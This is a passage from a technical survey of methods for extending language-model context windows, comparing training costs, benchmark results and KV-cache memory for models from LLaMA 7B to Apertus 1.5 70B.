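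Fine-tuning without interpolation worked much less well. After 10,000 steps on 8,192-token passages, the 7B model's effective window had grown from 2,048 tokens to just 2,560. The training did stop the breakdown at 8,192 tokens, where perplexity fell from above 1,000 to 7.69. But the same model scored 7.21 at 2,048 tokens, so the additional text was making its predictions slightly worse. Dividing the positions by four had achieved far more with a tenth of the training. Early in 2023, someone who knew only ordinary fine-tuning would have found the window limit hard to remove, but it became much easier once the interpolation formula was public.

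### Longer windows from less training

YaRN needed fewer steps. Peng and colleagues started from Llama 2, which has a 4,096-token window, and set the scale factor to 16. They trained the 7B and 13B models for 400 steps on 65,536-token pieces of PG19, a collection of old books. Each step used 64 pieces, for a total of 1.7 billion tokens, and the 7B run took 256 A100-hours. They then trained for another 200 steps at a scale factor of 32, which added 128 A100-hours.

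The second run still trained on pieces of 65,536 tokens, but the 7B model also worked on texts twice as long, so the last doubling required no training text of the new length. The model's perplexity on mathematical texts fell from 2.45 at 65,536 tokens to 2.37 at 131,072, and it found the passkey in more than 99 percent of trials across the whole window. The model whose training had stopped at a scale factor of 16 failed at 131,072 tokens, with a perplexity above 10.

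Other 7B models took more computing to extend. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, position interpolation to 16,384 tokens took 640 A100-hours, and Code Llama, with a window of about 100,000 tokens, took 6,400. Another project used NTK-aware scaling to reach about 50,000 tokens and took 64,000 A100-hours. The projects that used the most computing may have improved their models in other ways, but the YaRN runs suggest that lengthening the window doesn't require nearly that much.

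Some of the gain needs no training. With YaRN's formulas alone, the older LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 3.45 on ten long documents at 32,768 tokens, sixteen times its original window. Training for 400 steps lowered this to 2.77. With position interpolation at the same scale factor, the model was unusable before training, with a perplexity above 100, and had a perplexity of 3.57 afterward.

### How LongLoRA fits the job on one machine

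All these runs changed every weight in the model. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *LongLoRA*, reduced the hardware needed to a single machine with eight A100s. (Yukang Chen, the first author, is not the Chen cited for position interpolation.) Their method combines a form of attention that takes less compute during training with a modified form of LoRA.

Attention requires a lot of computation on long passages because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. In Llama 2 7B, attention accounts for about a quarter of all computation at 8,192 tokens and 72 percent at 65,536.

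LongLoRA reduces the number of comparisons with shifted sparse attention. It divides the passage into four groups and lets tokens attend only within their own group. For a passage of n tokens, four groups of n/4 need 4 × (n/4)² = n²/4 comparisons, a quarter as many as full attention. In a passage of 8,192 tokens, the first group contains tokens 1 to 2,048 and the second contains tokens 2,049 to 4,096. The drawback is that token 2,049 can't attend to any earlier token.

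To connect the groups, LongLoRA shifts their boundaries by half a group in half of the attention heads. In those heads, one group runs from token 1,025 to token 3,072, so token 2,049 can use information from the 1,024 tokens before it. The next layer can pass that information to the rest of token 2,049's group, and over many layers the information can cross the whole passage. The amount of computation stays the same because the groups are no larger.

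Moving the boundaries leaves half a group at each end of the passage. The standard version puts the halves together, which could let early tokens receive information from the end of the text they are supposed to predict. LongLoRA therefore tested a variant that keeps the halves apart. Its perplexity was 8.03, against 8.04 for the standard version, so joining the halves seems to make no practical difference.

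At 32,768 tokens, a model trained with ordinary attention had a perplexity of 8.04. Training in four fixed groups gave 9.47, and adding the shift lowered this to 8.08. After training, the model returns to ordinary attention across the whole text, so it runs in the same software as any other Llama model, and its predictions are better than if it had kept the groups.

LoRA was harder to adapt. The team first applied it to the attention layers alone, as is usual. With a window of 32,768 tokens, this gave a perplexity of 11.44, compared with 8.08 when they trained all the weights. Enlarging LoRA's matrices by raising their rank from 8 to 256 made the result slightly worse, at 11.98.

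The remedy was to train two small parts of the model that LoRA normally leaves unchanged, the embedding and the normalisation layers. The embedding, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers before the first layer, holds less than 2 percent of the weights. The normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network at a steady scale, hold about 0.004 percent. Adding the normalisation layers to LoRA training reduced perplexity to 10.49, adding the embedding instead reduced it to 8.29, and adding both reduced it to 8.12, almost as good as full fine-tuning. The team found this by experiment, not from a theory of how the model represents position. A developer who tested a window limit only against standard LoRA would have overestimated how well the limit holds.

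Training Llama 2 7B for a thousand steps on the eight-GPU machine took 5.2 hours (42 GPU-hours) for a window of 8,192 tokens, 24.6 hours (197 GPU-hours) for 32,768, and 52.4 hours (419 GPU-hours) for 65,536. At 65,536 tokens, standard LoRA took 92.5 hours and full fine-tuning ran out of memory. The same machine could extend the 7B model to 100,000 tokens and the 70B model to 32,768. The team notes that consumer cards such as Nvidia's 3090 Ti are sufficient for the shortest extension.

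### Losses on short tasks

The loss on short texts varied a good deal between tasks. Accuracy fell especially far on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a short paragraph. The original LLaMA 7B answered 76.1 percent correctly. After Chen and colleagues extended it with position interpolation, it scored 73.2 percent with a window of 8,192 tokens and 64.7 percent with a window of 32,768. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the longest extension lowered the score by only 2.7 points.

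Peng and colleagues compared the methods on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25 percent. They extended LLaMA 7B's context window sixteenfold with each method and trained every version for 400 steps.

| Version of LLaMA 7B | MMLU score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Original, 2,048 tokens | 35.7 |
| Position interpolation, 32,768 tokens | 25.9 |
| NTK-aware scaling, 32,768 tokens | 27.7 |
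| NTK-by-parts, 32,768 tokens | 32.7 |
| YaRN, 32,768 tokens | 30.0 |

With position interpolation, the model did hardly better than guessing. YaRN did worse than NTK-by-parts, so its temperature correction may improve results on long texts but make them somewhat worse on short ones.

Llama 2 lost less when YaRN extended its window. The 7B model's score fell from 43.8 to 42.5 with a window of 65,536 tokens and to 41.7 with 131,072. The 13B model's score fell from 55.8 to 52.8 and 51.9 at the same lengths. Peng and colleagues call the degradation minimal, which is fair for the 7B model but generous for the 13B model's loss of almost four points.

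Some of this damage probably comes from the training text, because old books are too narrow a source for a general model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Pile with RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, the 7B model with an 8,192-token window scored 75.5 on BoolQ, within a point of the original model. The company Together used position interpolation to extend Llama 2 7B to 32,768 tokens. The extended model lost only half a point on MMLU but more than five points on a test of school science questions.

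These losses matter less than they seem to for someone building an agent, because the original weights still exist and a harness can send short requests to the original model and long ones to the extended version. With LongLoRA, the two versions share nearly all their weights, so keeping both takes little extra storage.

### Better data, and a price in dollars

Long documents are scarce, so newer methods build long training passages from short ones. NExtLong, published in 2025, breaks up the useful text with distractors, which are passages that resemble it but don't help. PolicyLong, by a team at Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also chooses its material according to what is currently difficult for the model.

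Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLong*, begin with an ordinary document and find the tokens that the model is least sure about. They measure this by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The surrounding words serve as a search query, and the search returns other documents that might contain a clue. The program then puts each candidate B in front of the document and measures the relative fall in entropy at the uncertain token x:

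ΔH = (H(x) − H(x given B)) / H(x)

If the fall exceeds a threshold, B helps to predict something in the document. The program then looks for texts similar to B to use as distractors. It shuffles the helpful texts and the distractors together and places them all before the document, filling the window. To predict the uncertain token, the model now has to find the right helpful text among many distractors, possibly 100,000 tokens back.

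Jia and colleagues extended the window of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. They trained it in four stages of one billion tokens each and repeated the selection with the current model before every stage. They tested it on RULER, a suite of 13 artificial tasks such as retrieving one of many planted facts, with scores from 0 to 100. The score rose from 65.4 to 71.1 at 65,536 tokens and from 63.2 to 66.0 at 131,072. The average across six tests of short-text ability barely changed, from 58.99 to 59.04, so lengthening the window need not cause the losses seen in 2023.

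The gain at full length is small because Qwen2.5-3B already did fairly well there before the training. Training on four billion tokens of NExtLong data instead slightly lowered its score at 131,072 tokens, to 61.7. Results like these compare ways of making training data, but they are weaker evidence about what it takes to remove a limit that restricts what a model can do.

Llama 3 8B, released in 2024 with a window of 8,192 tokens, is a better test. *LongCapHarness* (Zhang and He, 2026) reports that its average RULER score over five lengths from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens was 17.8 before NExtLong training and 81.5 after. The training used 64 H100s for 15 hours, or 960 GPU-hours. That would cost $3,696 at the $3.85 an hour that the cloud company Nebius charged for an H100 in September 2026.

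For PolicyLong, Zhang and He estimate 483 H100-hours and $1,859. They scaled NExtLong's hours by the amount of computation, which is roughly

6 × training tokens × (parameters + layers × passage length × width)

where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of width 4,096, so at 131,072 tokens the bracket is 8 billion plus 17.2 billion. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers of width 2,048, which gives 3 billion plus 9.7 billion, about half as much. With equal numbers of training tokens, the cost is also about half. The second term represents attention, and at this length it dominates in both models.

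The PolicyLong estimate covers only training. Selecting the data requires more passes through the model, but Jia and colleagues ran most of that work alongside the training and reported that it added almost no time. They also trained a larger model, OLMo3-7B, on 50 billion tokens. If the cost per token were the same as in NExtLong's four-billion-token run, this training would cost about $46,000.

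*LongCapHarness* is mainly about a cheaper method that does not lengthen the window. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that divide a long task into steps, each small enough for Llama 3 8B's original window. Developing the programs cost an estimated $541. With them, Llama 3 8B averaged 79.3 across RULER and another suite, against 70.2 for the NExtLong version. This comparison favours the programs, because GPT-5.6 Sol developed them on sample questions from the same test suites. Ordinary code also solves many of the tasks outright, such as looking up a planted value. On real documents of more than 128,000 tokens, PolicyLong's version of Qwen2.5-3B did better than the programs.

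### What rescaling achieves without any training

Methods that extend the window without fine-tuning have improved since 2023. Tang and colleagues tested Jet-Long, which rescales only the distances between faraway tokens, on the chat version of Qwen3-8B. At 131,072 tokens, four times its trained window, the unmodified model scored 3.0 on RULER. YaRN without training raised the score to 56.9, and Jet-Long raised it to 68.9. Jet-Long also works on models that already have long windows. At a million tokens, four times its trained length, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 26.8 unmodified, 57.7 with YaRN and 64.0 with Jet-Long.

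Jet-Long also preserves performance on shorter texts. At its original length of 256,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 74.7 both unmodified and with Jet-Long, but 62.2 with YaRN's scale factor fixed in advance. At 65,536 to 131,072 tokens, Jet-Long processes input 12 to 17 percent more slowly than a fast standard implementation of attention, though for Qwen3-8B it generates output no more slowly.

Larger extensions are less successful. On Llama 3 8B, Jet-Long scored 57.6 at 65,536 tokens, eight times the original window, and 43.9 at 131,072, sixteen times. The unmodified model scored zero at both lengths. Tang and colleagues did not compare their method with fine-tuning under matched conditions, but the NExtLong average allows a rough comparison. Even if the NExtLong version had scored 100 at the three shorter lengths, it would have needed to average at least 54 at the two longest to reach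 its overall average of 81.5. Jet-Long averaged 51 there. The real gap is probably much wider, since no model of this size gets everything right at the shorter lengths. A few thousand dollars of training therefore still improves results when the original window is very short, but the free method may be enough for a fourfold extension.

### Extension as one stage of a larger project

Developers who want a general-purpose model with a long window use much more training. Apertus is a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how version 1.5 added images and sound and extended the window fourfold to 262,144 tokens. The extension had four phases, which trained the models on passages of about 32,000, 65,000, 131,000 and 262,000 tokens.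 The 8B model used about 90 billion tokens in these phases and the 70B model about 78 billion, not counting some material carried over from the previous stage.

The old window was 65,536 tokens, so half the phases covered lengths that the previous version could already handle. The team probably retrained on those lengths because the first stage of the new multimodal training had used passages of 8,192 tokens, which can weaken a model's performance on longer ones. Later, after the team taught the models to follow instructions with passages of 16,384 tokens, the models became worse at finding information in long texts, and the team added a separate stage of long examples to repair this. Anyone who extends a window and then fine-tunes the model for another purpose may have to add a similar stage.

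The training data included artificial exercises as well as real documents. In one exercise, the model had to count how often certain words occurred in a long text. In another, it had to put the shuffled sections of a document back in order. The team had trouble finding enough long documents with images. In the phase with 131,000-token passages, only about a third of the image material came from documents of roughly the right length, and the rest came from shorter ones.

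Xu and colleagues report that a technique for dividing the 70B model among many GPUs halved the training speed at long lengths, so they switched it off for this stage. The program that converted the models for testing also dropped the position-scaling setting without warning, which made the models look worse than they were. A long window depends on that setting even after billions of tokens of training, so someone who downloads an extended model with the wrong configuration may wrongly conclude that the extension failed.

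Scaling NExtLong's hours by the same formula gives about 20,000 H100-hours ($78,000) for the four phases of the 8B model and about 110,000 ($420,000) for the 70B model. These rough figures leave out the carried-over material. They also reflect what a well-resourced team chose to spend on a model meant for wide use, which is likely far more than the minimum needed for a working long window.

### Training with scarce memory

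Renting GPUs is the simplest way to get enough memory, but more efficient software can also reduce how much is needed. During fine-tuning, a GPU must hold the weights and the intermediate results for the whole passage, which the training program uses to work out how to change the weights. A simple implementation of attention also stores a score for every pair of tokens. FlashAttention, a widely used program, computes these scores in small blocks and discards them, so memory grows in proportion to the passage's length rather than its square. Without it, the LongLoRA team could not train Llama 2 7B with ordinary attention on 16,384-token passages, even on eight A100s.

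In *Long-Context Fine-Tuning with Limited VRAM*, Fedosov, Sazhin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a single Quadro RTX 5000, a card with 16 gigabytes of memory. They stored the frozen weights at four bits each, which takes about four gigabytes, and trained LoRA matrices on top. With ordinary attention, the card could handle passages of 2,048 tokens but not 4,096.

The method divides a passage into segments of 2,048 tokens and trains on one segment at a time. The keys and values of earlier segments move to the computer's main memory. For each block of queries, the program first compares short summaries of 64-token chunks, selects the most promising chunks, and then repeats the comparison with smaller groups inside them. It brings only the selected tokens' exact keys and values back to the GPU for the model to attend to. This allowed the GPU to train on passages of 16,384 tokens,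 and on 32,768 at lower speed.

Both methods gave practically the same results at 2,048 tokens, where ordinary training also fits. The two were not compared on longer passages. The program also has a flaw: all tokens in a block share one selection of chunks, which can reveal something about words that come later. After 100 to 200 million training tokens, the model begins to use this leaked information. Fedosov and colleagues therefore recommend the current version only for short fine-tuning runs.

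This experiment shows that extension-length training can fit on modest hardware, although it did not lengthen Qwen3-8B's window, which was already 32,768 tokens. Time then becomes the main constraint. The card processed about 218 tokens per second on 2,048-token passages. At that speed, training on the four billion tokens used in NExtLong or PolicyLong would take seven months. But position interpolation gave LLaMA 7B an effective window of 8,192 tokens after 200 steps, or about 105 million tokens of training. A run of that size would take between five and six days and end at about the point where the leak starts to matter.

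### The bill

The table below prices every GPU-hour at the Nebius rate of $3.85. This overstates the cost of the A100 runs, because A100s are older and slower than H100s and normally rent for less. The hours for position interpolation, YaRN and Code Llama come from Peng and colleagues, and those for NExtLong and PolicyLong from Zhang and He. The Apertus figures are the scaled estimates given above. The amounts exclude salaries, failed attempts and data preparation, which could easily exceed the rental bill for the smaller runs. But the code for YaRN and LongLoRA is public, so a newcomer doesn't have to repeat the research.

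| Method and model | Old window | New window | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.85 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation, LLaMA 7B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 640 (A100) | $2,464 |
| YaRN, LLaMA 7B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 128 (A100) | $493 |
| YaRN, Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 384 (A100) | $1,478 |
| LongLoRA, Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 8,192 | 42 (A100) | $160 |
| LongLoRA, Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 419 (A100) | $1,614 |
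| NTK-aware scaling, Code Llama 7B | 4,096 | about 100,000 | 6,400 (A100) | $24,640 |
| NExtLong, Llama 3 8B | 8,192 | 131,072 | 960 (H100) | $3,696 |
| PolicyLong, Qwen2.5-3B | 32,768 | 131,072 | 483 (H100, estimate) | $1,859 |
| Jet-Long, Qwen3-8B | 32,768 | 131,072 | none | $0 |
| Staged training, Apertus 1.5 8B | 65,536 | 262,144 | about 20,000 (H100, estimate) | about $78,000 |
| Staged training, Apertus 1.5 70B | 65,536 | 262,144 | about 110,000 (H100, estimate) | about $420,000 |

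## What a longer window leaves unsolved

The table above shows what it takes to make a model accept a long text and still predict it well. Such a model may still not be able to do much with the text. A model's usable context is the longest input on which it still does a given task well. It is often shorter than the context window and varies from task to task.

### Why low perplexity and a found passkey prove little

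Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Most tokens are easy to predict from the last few sentences, so ignoring everything further back raises perplexity very little. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a fact far back in the text, as the name of the file an agent has to edit might. A model that uses the fact gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and one that misses it gives 0.001. The two averages differ by ln(900)/1,000, or 0.0068, which raises perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.76.

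Real models show the same pattern. Tang and colleagues extended Qwen3-1.7B with several methods and averaged the results over lengths from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens. Self-Extend and Jet-Long had perplexities of 11.85 and 11.72, about 1 percent apart, but RULER scores of 67.9 and 73.9. A dynamic version of NTK-aware scaling had a clearly worse perplexity (12.60) than Self-Extend but a slightly better RULER score (69.1).

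Passkey retrieval requires the model to find a number far back in its context, but the question repeats the words next to that number. An attention head that matches words can find the number without comparing or combining pieces of information.

### Tests that require more than lookup

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains 13 artificial tasks that a program can generate at any length. Eight are harder versions of the passkey test, in which the model may have to pick one number out of many similar ones or return every number filed under the same name. Another task scatters assignments such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text, and the model must list all the variables that equal 12345. In two tasks, the model must find the most frequent words in a long list, and in the other two, it must answer a question using one relevant paragraph among many irrelevant ones.

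The team ran 17 models on 500 examples of each task at each length from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens. All had an advertised window of at least 32,000 tokens. A model passed at a given length if its average score reached 85.6, which Llama 2 7B scored at 4,096 tokens. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the plain passkey test, but only ten passed at 32,768 tokens. GPT-4's average fell from 96.6 at the shortest length to 81.2 at the longest, and it passed at lengths up to 65,536. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that passed at every length.

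Yi-34B, a Chinese open-weight model with an advertised window of 200,000 tokens, often returned a wrong value that was located near the right one. In a task that involved finding common words, the prompt began with a worked example, and at 131,072 tokens more than 80 percent of Yi's output was a string copied from that example. An agent with the same weakness might repeat an old command instead of reacting to the newest result.

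RULER's tasks are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against preferring them to realistic ones. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore covers seven categories of task, most of them close to real use, such as questions about novels, summaries of legal documents and answers with citations. It tested 59 models at lengths from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B found the needle every time at every length. But its score fell from 67.0 to 14.0 on re-ranking, where the model reads a shuffled set of web passages and lists the ten most relevant to a query, and from 36.3 to 2.9 on answers with citations. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o fell only from 45.4 to 44.3 on citations, but from 86.9 to 50.0 on re-ranking.

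Part of the re-ranking drop comes from the task getting harder, not from how models process long text. A longer input contains more passages, and choosing the best ten out of many hundreds is harder than choosing them out of a few dozen. Longer inputs helped in one category, where the extra text consisted of worked examples of a classification task and Llama 3.1 8B improved from 71.3 to 83.9.

### Retrieval without shared words

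Matching words in the question to words in the text helps a lot in most of these tasks. *NoLiMa* (2025), short for "no literal matching", removes that help. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to supply the fact that the opera house is in Dresden and use it to find the relevant sentence among thousands of irrelevant ones.

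Models do this well in texts of under 1,000 tokens. *NoLiMa* reports that at 32,000 tokens, 11 of the tested models scored less than half their short-text scores, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. Longer deliberation before answering did not solve the problem. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored below 50 percent on longer inputs, according to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*.

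Small open-weight models do far worse. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 30.6 on NoLiMa at 4,096 tokens and 4.0 at 32,768, although its developer had trained it at that length. It still scored 75.4 at 32,768 tokens on a question-answering task, where the question usually shares words with the relevant passage. The paper's method, which adjusts RoPE according to the question, raised Qwen3-4B's score on the longest NoLiMa inputs only to 8.3, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 17.2 to 29.1.

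This matters for agents because an error report rarely uses the same words as the line of code that caused the error. In the invoice example, a wrong total might come from a function with neither "total" nor "rounding" in its name.

### Length that hurts even when retrieval works

A model might fail on a long input because it can't find the relevant part, or because it finds it but reasons badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated these two causes. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. They checked separately whether the model could recite the problem word for word.

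With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2 percent. At about 7,000 tokens, its accuracy on a task that only requires adding three numbers from a list had already fallen from 96 percent to 37 percent, while its score for reciting the list had fallen by 8 points.

Two further experiments help to explain why. In the first, the team blocked all attention to the filler, so the model could attend only to the facts and the question, and only the distance between them differed from the short version. At a distance of 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell from 86.1 to 66.5 percent on school mathematics and from 57.3 to 7.3 percent on coding, which points to the position encoding. In the second, the team put blank spaces before the problem and kept the facts next to the question. RoPE scores depend only on relative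 distance, so they should have been the same as in the short version, but Llama lost up to 20 points, probably because it spent attention on the blanks. The effect of "length alone" therefore seems to combine at least two separate effects.

Large commercial models were affected much less. With up to 30,000 blank tokens between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost no more than 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on mathematics. The figures for Claude are hard to interpret. Its exam score fell to 14.6 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests refusals or a formatting problem. The published rows for two of its four tasks are also identical, so one of them is probably a misprint.

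Where retrieval works, a simple remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. Du and colleagues found that this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent with 26,250 tokens of filler. A harness can automate this, so this weakness is less of an obstacle for agents than for people who paste a long document into a chat.

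Other researchers attribute most of the difficulty to finding the material. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa's design to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentence behind each answer. The two views are compatible, because Du and colleagues made retrieval as easy as they could to see what difficulty remained.

### Cheap extensions against long training

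RULER includes models that reached long windows by different routes.

| Model | Origin of the long window | 4,096 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta's training at 131,072 tokens | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | Training at 32,768, then rescaling only | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |
| Gradient's Llama 3 70B | Outside extension of an 8,192-token model | 95.1 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 |
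| Together's Llama 2 7B | Outside extension of a 4,096-token model | 88.2 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LongAlpaca 13B | Outside extension of a 4,096-token model | 60.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 2023 extensions, Together's model and LongAlpaca (a chat model from the LongLoRA team), were of little use at their advertised length of 32,000 tokens. LongAlpaca was weak even at 4,096 tokens, where the unextended Llama 2 7B scored 85.6, so length can't be its only problem.

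A year later the difference was much smaller. With rescaling alone, Qwen2 scored about 9 points below Llama 3.1 at 65,536 tokens and 13 below at 131,072. The extension by Gradient, a small American company, beat Meta's own model at the greatest length but lost at shorter ones. Small differences in this table mean little, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.0 at 131,072 tokens, ten points more than the much larger model in the same family.

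Llama 3 8B, whose 8,192-token window NExtLong extended for a few thousand dollars, allows a closer comparison. ProLong, from a group at Princeton, is the same model after about 40 billion tokens of further training, ten times as many as NExtLong used. Meta's successor to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, was released with a long window. The table gives their HELMET scores, averaged over five lengths from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. The figures for the original model and NExtLong come from Zhang and He, and the others are averages of results by Yen and colleagues.

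| HELMET category | Llama 3 8B, original | NExtLong | ProLong | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of planted facts | 18.0 | 82.6 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 12.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| Re-ranking | 7.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 41.8 |

The cheaper extension recovered at least three quarters of the performance of Meta's model, and the more expensive one recovered nearly all of it. These results call for caution because two teams ran the tests, and because ProLong and HELMET share several authors, who may have had these tasks in mind when they trained the model. But RULER gives a similar result. Llama 3 8B averaged 87.4 after extension with EntropyLong, the predecessor of PolicyLong, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 86.9 over the same lengths. Meta's model of the same size also fails at most of what an extended model still can't do at 131,072 tokens.

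The choice of training data matters as much as the amount. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended a 7B model that reads images of document pages from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. Training on 5 billion tokens of questions about long documents raised the model's average score at the two longest test lengths from 50.6 to 57.7, while training on the same number of tokens of whole-document transcription lowered it to 33.2. Texts of mixed lengths worked better than texts that were nearly all close to the target length, and the best mixture of tasks had four parts finding facts to one part reasoning about them. The resulting model kept working at 262,144 and 524,288 tokens with no additional training.

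### Where models stand in 2026

Small models still have a usable context well below their windows by RULER's standard, which is a score of 85.6. Qwen2.5-3B passed that mark only at 8,192 tokens, both before and after Jia and colleagues extended it, although its scores at longer lengths improved. OLMo3-7B, trained by the same method on 50 billion tokens, scored 73.3 at 65,536 tokens. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, from July 2025, scores about the same at its full trained length of 262,144 tokens. These results are much better than in 2023, when an extended model typically scored 63 at 32,768 tokens, but they still leave room for an agent to make many errors.

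A model the size of Qwen2.5-3B still does poorly on harder material, and no window length will make it understand a code base. LongBench-v2 consists of difficult four-choice questions about real documents, so guessing gives 25 percent. With its window extended, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27.1 percent on documents of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and 31.5 percent on longer ones.

The leading models of 2026 do much better. *VELC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) tested whether models could find a figure in a long text, compare it with a claim and accept or reject the claim. Claude Fable 5 was right 92 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 88.1 percent. The open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 both scored 77.9 percent, making nearly three times as many errors as Claude Fable 5, the best closed model. Guessing would be right about half the time. The task is closer to lookup than NoLiMa's is, and a single accuracy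 figure doesn't separate errors caused by length from those a model would also make on a one-page text.

For an agent, though, the gain should be measured against the original window. If a model's window grows from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens but the model works reliably only up to 16,384, the agent still has four times as much room as before, enough to fit the invoice job several times over.

### The memory a long text occupies

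Extended models also cost more to run, because of what the program has to keep in memory. To avoid recomputing the whole text for each new token, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which together form the KV cache. The space per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each and 128 numbers per head. At 16-bit precision, or two bytes per number, that makes 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or 512 KiB, for a token that may be a comma. A text of 131,072 tokens needs 64 GiB, about five times as much as the model's own weights.

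Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads, but each group of four shares one set of keys and values, so the program stores 8 sets instead of 32. This shrinks the cache to 128 KiB per token and 16 GiB for the full length.

Cache quantisation reduces the memory further by rounding each stored number to fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the cache to a quarter of its size, plus a little for the scaling factors that convert the numbers back to their original range. The rounding loses some precision, and how much this worsens the model's output depends on the rounding scheme and the task.

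| Tokens in cache | Llama 2 7B, 16 bits | Llama 3 8B, 16 bits | Llama 3 8B, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2 GiB | 0.5 GiB | 0.125 GiB |
| 32,768 | 16 GiB | 4 GiB | 1 GiB |
| 131,072 | 64 GiB | 16 GiB | 4 GiB |

With weights and cache at four bits, Llama 3 8B needs 8 to 9 gigabytes for a full 131,072 tokens, plus some working memory, so it fits on a 16-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Llama 2 7B, which lacks grouped-query attention, needs about 20 gigabytes and doesn't fit, though it would at half that number of tokens.

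### The computation, and what it costs per task

The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the text's length, but the rest of the network does the same work per token at any length, so total computation grows more slowly than the square at first. The formula used above for training computation also gives the proportions here. For Llama 3 8B, attention adds work per token equivalent to about 1.1 billion parameters at 8,192 tokens and 17.2 billion at 131,072, on top of 8 billion for the weights. Reading 16 times as much text therefore takes about 44 times as much computation.

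On one H100, Tang and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B with Jet-Long at 33,830 input tokens per second for texts of 4,096 tokens and 10,382 for texts of 131,072. Reading the longer text therefore takes about 13 seconds and costs 1.4 cents at the Nebius rate. Writing is slower because the GPU has to fetch the entire cache from memory for every new token. At that length the model wrote 58 tokens per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens took 17 seconds and cost just under 2 cents.

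Grouped heads speed up writing because there is less to fetch, but all 32 query heads still make their comparisons. Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. A lightweight scoring step selects a limited number of earlier tokens, and the model computes full attention only over those. Selecting 2,048 tokens out of 131,072 cuts the full attention computation by a factor of 64. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2025, works this way. The scoring step must still process every token, and the program normally keeps the whole cache because tokens skipped at one step may be selected at a later one.

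Resending an agent's whole record to the model at every step multiplies the cost of reading it. If a task has 100 steps and each adds about 1,311 tokens, the record grows to 131,072 tokens, but the model reads 6.6 million in total. Zhang and He cite an October 2026 price of two cents per million input tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, so the input for the whole task would cost 13 cents. For OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, they cite 4 dollars per million, or 40 cents for text already in the cache, so the same input would cost about 26 dollars without the cache and 3 dollars with it. Output costs extra in each case.

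### Could the running cost act as a brake?

For a single agent, the cost of using a longer window doesn't appear to be a barrier to anyone who can pay to extend it. The extension costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, while an H100 rents for $3.85 an hour and easily fits an 8B model with a full cache.

With larger models, the weights take up most of the memory. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, so its cache takes 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB at 131,072 tokens. Its weights take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. A full-length conversation therefore adds less than a third to the memory needed to load the model.

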